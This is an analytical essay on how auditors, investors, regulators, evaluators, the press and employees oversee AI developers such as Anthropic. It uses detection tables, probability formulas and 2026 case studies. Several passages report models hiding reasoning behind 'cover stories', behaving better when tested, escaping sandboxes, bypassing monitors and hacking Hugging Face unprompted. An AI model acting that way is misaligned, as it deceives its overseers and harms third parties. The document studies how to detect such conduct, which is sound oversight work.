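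Her account has the usual weaknesses of anonymous reporting. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and two dozen sources can't establish how many of their colleagues agree. Outsiders also can't check the claim about containment without a named model or a test result. Still, so many people are unlikely to have invented the same debate at two rival companies.

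The warning also didn't stop Anthropic's shares from ending the month higher. Employees who keep quiet to protect their wealth may be overestimating what a general warning would cost them, though a detailed one, with dates and test results, could cost much more.

The most relevant official documents are probably the confidential summaries about internal use that California requires. If the companies have assessed the catastrophic risks of these models, the OES should receive a summary. Axios's readers can't know whether it has, or whether the summary matches what employees told Mills.

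### Checking which channels are open

When California publishes its first incident figures in January 2027, readers can compare them with incidents the press has already reported. If the total is zero, either the threshold is too high or developers aren't reporting, and a clean record with the OES will mean very little. A subpoena is better evidence that a regulator is seeing internal documents. For the federal framework, useful evidence would be a statement from either side that names the model, the testing dates and any change the government asked for.

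Readers can judge press coverage of a company by checking who first reported each of its last ten or so safety problems. If the company was always first, it may be unusually open, or reporters may have no sources there. Stories that quote internal messages or describe a meeting suggest that somebody inside is talking to reporters. Readers can also check whether the publisher has a contract with the company and whether its articles mention it.

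The employees' channel is the hardest to judge from outside, but a job applicant can ask to see the secrecy and exit agreements before signing anything. The important terms cover whether former staff may criticise the company, whether they keep their shares if they do, and whether they can still sell those shares when colleagues can. The agreements should also say explicitly that employees may contact regulators without telling the company. The applicant can then read what named former employees have said. Broad statements of concern are common, so a few specific accounts of a skipped test or an overruled objection are much better evidence that people feel free to talk.

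## Finding what nobody is paid to notice

A reader can look for a developer's blind spots by drawing a table with monitors as columns and possible problems as rows, then answering the four questions for each cell. Anthropic is a good developer to start with because it gained analysts, public shareholders and embedded evaluators in a few months of 2026, and outsiders know more about its arrangements than about those of most of its rivals.

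### The table for Anthropic

In each cell, A means the monitor has access to evidence of the problem, U that it understands the evidence, R that it has a reason to look, and T that it can tell someone with the power to act. "All" means the monitor meets all four conditions tolerably well.

METR gets all four letters for the understated research acceleration. It had internal data, the expertise to interpret it, and a reputation that depends on finding problems like this one, and it published its conclusion despite the redactions.

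METR would have got fewer letters for its work on Claude Mythos 5.1, which it assessed before release. METR (2026) reported relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The letters therefore describe one piece of work, and a reader has to check them again whenever the terms change.

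"Litigators" in the table are the SEC, attorneys general and private lawyers, who can all demand documents once they have grounds. "AI regulators" are the state offices that receive safety reports and the federal officials who test models before release. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Problem | Auditors | Analysts and investors | Raters and insurers | Litigators | AI regulators | Evaluators | Press and watchdogs | Employees | Any complete cell? |
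|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated revenue | All | URT | AUT | All | – | – | URT | All | Yes |
| Stolen model weights | – | RT | URT | URT | UT | U | URT | AUT | No |
| Harm to users | – | RT | RT | All | – | – | All | AUT | Yes |
| Broken safety commitment | – | T | – | URT | URT | All | All, if the promise is public | AUT | Yes |
| Unsafe model used only inside the company | – | – | – | RT | UR | URT | RT | AUT | No |
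| Understated research acceleration | – | – | – | RT | R | All | RT | AUT | Yes, one |
| Model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested | – | – | – | T | R | ART | RT | AT | No, and no U anywhere |

These entries are judgements, and someone who knows a monitor well might change several of them. Even a cell with all four letters doesn't guarantee detection. Auditors have all four for misstated revenue, but they exposed only about one fraud in ten in Dyck and colleagues' study.

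Harm to users is well covered because an injured user already has evidence, and a lawyer can earn a share of the damages. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a Californian seeks damages over the design of the model GPT-4o and a court order requiring OpenAI to protect other users. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The public can read the allegations in both cases whether or not the plaintiffs win. Private and state lawyers could also sue Anthropic.

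Many monitors would like to know about stolen weights, but only insiders are likely to see the evidence. The SEC's rule on cyberattacks applies once managers decide that a theft is material, and California's SB 53 counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign government that copied the weights and used them quietly might trigger neither rule.

No cell has all four letters for an unsafe model that stays inside the company, either. Employees lack only a reward for speaking, while reporters have a reason to look and a way to publish. Together they have all four letters, which made the account in Axios possible, but this route depends on employees willing to risk their jobs. METR has also looked at internal use, but its pilot at four companies covered a single month.

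The bottom row is the worst because no monitor has a U, so combining monitors can't fill the gap. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Understanding can improve, since in Anthropic's experiment with a model given a secret aim, the teams that could inspect the model's inner workings found the aim. For now, progress on this row depends more on research than on hiring more monitors.

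### How the chances add up

Suppose several monitors might notice the same problem, each with its own probability p. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 minus the chance that all of them miss it:

combined chance = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If five monitors each had an independent 10% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, so the figures here and in the calculations below are illustrative.

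Independence is a strong assumption. If all five monitors read the same company report, they will all miss anything the company left out. Let s be the chance that the report contains any sign of the problem. If each monitor still has a 10% chance of noticing overall, its chance of spotting a sign that is there must be 10% ÷ s, and the combined chance is:

combined chance = s × [1 − (1 − p ÷ s)ⁿ]

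| Chance that the report contains a sign | Chance that at least one of five monitors notices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 41% |

The combined chance can't exceed s however many people read the report, so adding a page of evidence may do more good than adding a reader.

Some of METR's own work shows how easily outside opinions can end up relying on the same source. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Their assessment of Anthropic's argument was useful, but it provided no independent check on facts that Anthropic had omitted. METR had more information when it reviewed the February report, and caught a miscounted survey answer that someone with only Anthropic's summary would have repeated.

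By the same arithmetic, losing a monitor matters much more in some places than in others. If n independent monitors each have the same chance p of noticing a problem, losing one lowers the chance that at least one of them notices it by p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks as n grows.

| Monitors before | Chance for each | Combined chance before | After losing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 30% |
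| 2 | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 15 | 10% | 79% | 77% |

This fits the research on ordinary companies. Accounts got worse and pollution rose mainly where few analysts were watching, and after a newspaper closed, misconduct rose mainly in counties that had only one daily. This pattern doesn't prove that detection was the reason, since small companies differ from large ones in other ways. But we should expect it even if every analyst is equally good.

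Anthropic's fifteen or so analysts probably detect less than the last row of that table suggests, because they read the same filings and listen to the same calls. If the filings had a 20% chance of containing a sign of the problem, fifteen analysts would together have a 20% chance of noticing it, and adding or removing one would make no visible difference. Losing one evaluator can matter much more, because METR has the only complete cell in the row for understated acceleration.

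Anthropic said in October that it was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators are good news, but those with different specialities can't stand in for one another. A biology expert, for example, would be unlikely to replace METR in assessing research acceleration.

The companies' worries about secrecy could also keep the number of evaluators low. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This restriction is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but with so few qualified teams, it could leave each developer with a single evaluator for its most serious problems, and no evaluator could compare two developers directly.

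### What the table gets right and wrong about 2026

Anthropic's record is too short for a test, so the events below include some at OpenAI and one at AISI, the British government's institute.

| Event | Who outside noticed first | Does the table predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | The victim | No |
| An agent attacks a software project during an AISI test | The project's maintainer | No |
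| Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse have a gap for eleven months | Apparently nobody; Anthropic disclosed it | No |
| OpenAI allegedly breaks its safety commitments | The Midas Project, a watchdog | Yes |
| ChatGPT allegedly harms users | Users and their lawyers | Yes |
| Anthropic understates its research acceleration | METR | Yes |
| Unreleased models are hard to control | Employees, through Axios | Yes, by combining two monitors |

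The four successes out of seven prove little, because anyone who fills in the table now already knows about these events. The misses are more useful. In two of them, the target noticed the attack, but the table has no column for victims. Victims can see the damage and have a strong reason to look for the cause. However, they can't help with a problem that hasn't hurt anyone yet, and many have worse security than Hugging Face.

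The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI show that how easily outsiders can check a developer depends on what it has promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's September accusation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for a loss of control over its models. Anyone can check whether a document exists. The group's February complaint was harder to settle because it depended on the meaning of a rule whose wording OpenAI called "ambiguous", according to Fortune. A developer that wants to be easy to check should promise things that outsiders can see.

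The rows need as much thought as the columns. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). But Barry (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. A careful reader could have added "a hacking test that attacks a real company" to the rows before July. One way to choose rows is to read capability test results and ask what would happen if a model used each ability at the wrong moment.

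### How the table can mislead

A long list of monitors can make a developer look well watched even when they all ask about the same thing. One check is to remove each monitor from the list in turn and see whether any question would go unasked. Several of the banks that cover Anthropic could probably be removed without losing a safety question. Conversely, a monitor may have the right job title but no duty to ask. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought California was wrong to settle for a version that did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

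Press coverage can also be mistaken for detection. Reporters covered that attack heavily but did not discover it. *This one was different from anything we had handled before* (Fadilpašić, 2026) relied on the victim's disclosure on 20 July, and two days later *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) followed OpenAI's admission. Articles like these spread important news. But if every story about a developer's safety traces back to the developer's own announcements, the press has not yet detected anything there.

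Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a certain problem, and then nobody reports one. If outsiders never raise false alarms, the new estimate is:

chance after silence = p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the estimated chance of a problem before taking outsiders' silence into account, and d is the chance that outsiders would detect such a problem. If d is 90%, silence lowers the estimate from 30% to 4%. If d is 10%, silence lowers it only to 28%.

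In May, METR accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. METR had good reason to rely on that silence. A company that had automated a whole field of research would probably boast about it, and its competitors would notice, so d was high. The value of d is much lower for misbehaviour in a developer's private tests. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things like escape a sandbox or try to bypass a monitor. Many of these episodes were not yet public.

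That number needs some care because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some of them designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have hurt anyone. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not otherwise solve. But a reader who counted only the published cases would have underestimated, by a factor of hundreds or more, how often models misbehave.

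Finally, a company may move a problem to where nobody is looking, sometimes without meaning to hide it. Managers who feel watched by analysts sometimes meet a forecast by cutting spending that outsiders can't see. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping its strongest models in-house and offering only products built on them. According to Mills, some people see this as a solution to the danger of releasing the models. It would protect the public from misuse, but it would also remove the models from federal testing before release and from the researchers, customers and short sellers who can test anything on sale. Oversight would then depend on employees, embedded evaluators and the confidential summaries that California requires.

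A growing gap between what a company achieves and what it documents is one sign that this is happening. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. When a developer announces a result like that, readers can ask which model produced it, how long staff have been using the model and whether anyone outside the company has tested it.

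### Comparing the remedies

Five changes could fill some of the incomplete cells. They differ in what they cost and in how well researchers have tested them.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost | Where it would help Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change who pays | Strong: a randomised trial in Gujarat | A common fund and someone to run it | Accenture's evaluations |
| Widen access | Weak to moderate: Anthropic's experiment with four teams, METR's reviews | Staff time and risk of leaks | Unsafe internal models, models that recognise tests |
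| Guarantee publication | Moderate: press releases about workplace inspections | Lost secrets | Understated acceleration |
| Reward insiders | Moderate: healthcare fraud, from only 17 cases | Awards, false or trivial reports | Stolen weights, unsafe internal models |
| Give an existing monitor a new question | Weak: mostly indirect | Small | Broken commitments, unsafe internal models |

Changing who pays is the reform with the best evidence, and the trial also shows why lighter reforms may fail. Gujarat already had strict rules on paper. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that each audit team needed certain degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could audit no more than 15 factories a year. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet 29% of readings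 under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper audit would have cost at most of them, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

A law on AI evaluators could easily require qualifications and rotation. In Gujarat, these requirements did not stop auditors from filing false reports while factories chose and paid them and the regulator rarely checked. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence, though not from the randomised part of the trial, that paying auditors for accuracy improved their reports further. For AI, a fund could pay a bonus to evaluators who find a fault that another team has planted.

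Good evaluation need not be expensive, but it requires qualified people and permission to look, which are scarce. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Even at an assumed $500,000 a year per person, that comes to about $260,000, plus the free tokens METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic plans to spend about $200 million a year on its work with Accenture, which is less than half a percent of its revenue at the 2026 rate.

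Access is therefore worth more than money to an evaluator like METR, and a second team would add more than a longer visit by METR. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. A second team could reach a different conclusion from the same records. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but pledging to work with them doesn't settle what they may see.

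Guaranteed publication would be a significant burden only for the developer. Dario Amodei has said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI has promised "editorial independence". But Reuters found that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because trade secrets often overlap with evidence about risk. Even a heavily cut report can be valuable. Cotra had not seen the full version of METR's assessment when she wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy on 6 November that the company had already crossed its threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it might cross it soon.

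Rewards for insiders would help most with problems that only employees can see. Existing rewards cover lying to investors much better than they cover staying silent about a danger without lying. A reward for reporting an unsafe internal model would need a definition of "unsafe" that an employee could apply without a lawyer. It might also bring in many weak reports, though the healthcare cases showed no sign of this.

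Asking an existing monitor to check something new is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so and thinks it should next time. California could also require developers to report any test in which a model reaches a real computer without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt.

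A developer can have mixed motives for seeking stronger rules. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, whose main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who suspected that stronger rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Even if the expert is right, OpenAI's motive matters less than whether the rule would require information that nobody else collects.

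The most promising approach for Anthropic is to start with the easiest changes. The trust could request a review, and a reader whom Anthropic did not choose could check the redactions. A common fund would take longer because several companies or a government would have to agree on it, but the Gujarat trial suggests it is the option most likely to work for Accenture's part of the work. None of these changes would be enough for models that recognise when they are being tested. Wider access would help with those models only to the extent that evaluators learn to interpret their inner workings.

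### The case against more scrutiny

Every monitor takes time from people who could be making the models safer. METR needed about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff for one assessment, and ten evaluators asking similar questions would be a burden, particularly for a small developer. Monitors may also relax because others are watching. An investor who hears that METR has people inside Anthropic may stop asking about safety, even though METR covers only part of it. The combined-chance formula treats the other monitors' effort as fixed, so it overstates the benefit of adding one if they relax.

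Leaks are a more serious objection. Anthropic says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors as well as competitors. Reuters reports that both companies also worry about embedded evaluators taking secrets to rivals, and have discussed assigning staff to observe the evaluators at work. An observer might prevent a leak, but might also discourage employees from talking frankly to the evaluator. The danger of leaks is a strong argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against letting one more trusted team read the full evidence, since that team could work under the same security rules as METR.

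Scrutiny can also make a developer care more about looking safe than being safe. A company that expects graders to penalise each reported incident may stop recording borderline ones. If its reputation depends on a few well-known tests, its researchers have a reason to train models to pass them, and the models may learn to recognise tests. More scrutiny of that kind would worsen the problem in the bottom row of the table. Evaluators can limit this by keeping some tests secret and changing them often, though this makes it harder for outsiders to compare results from one model to the next.
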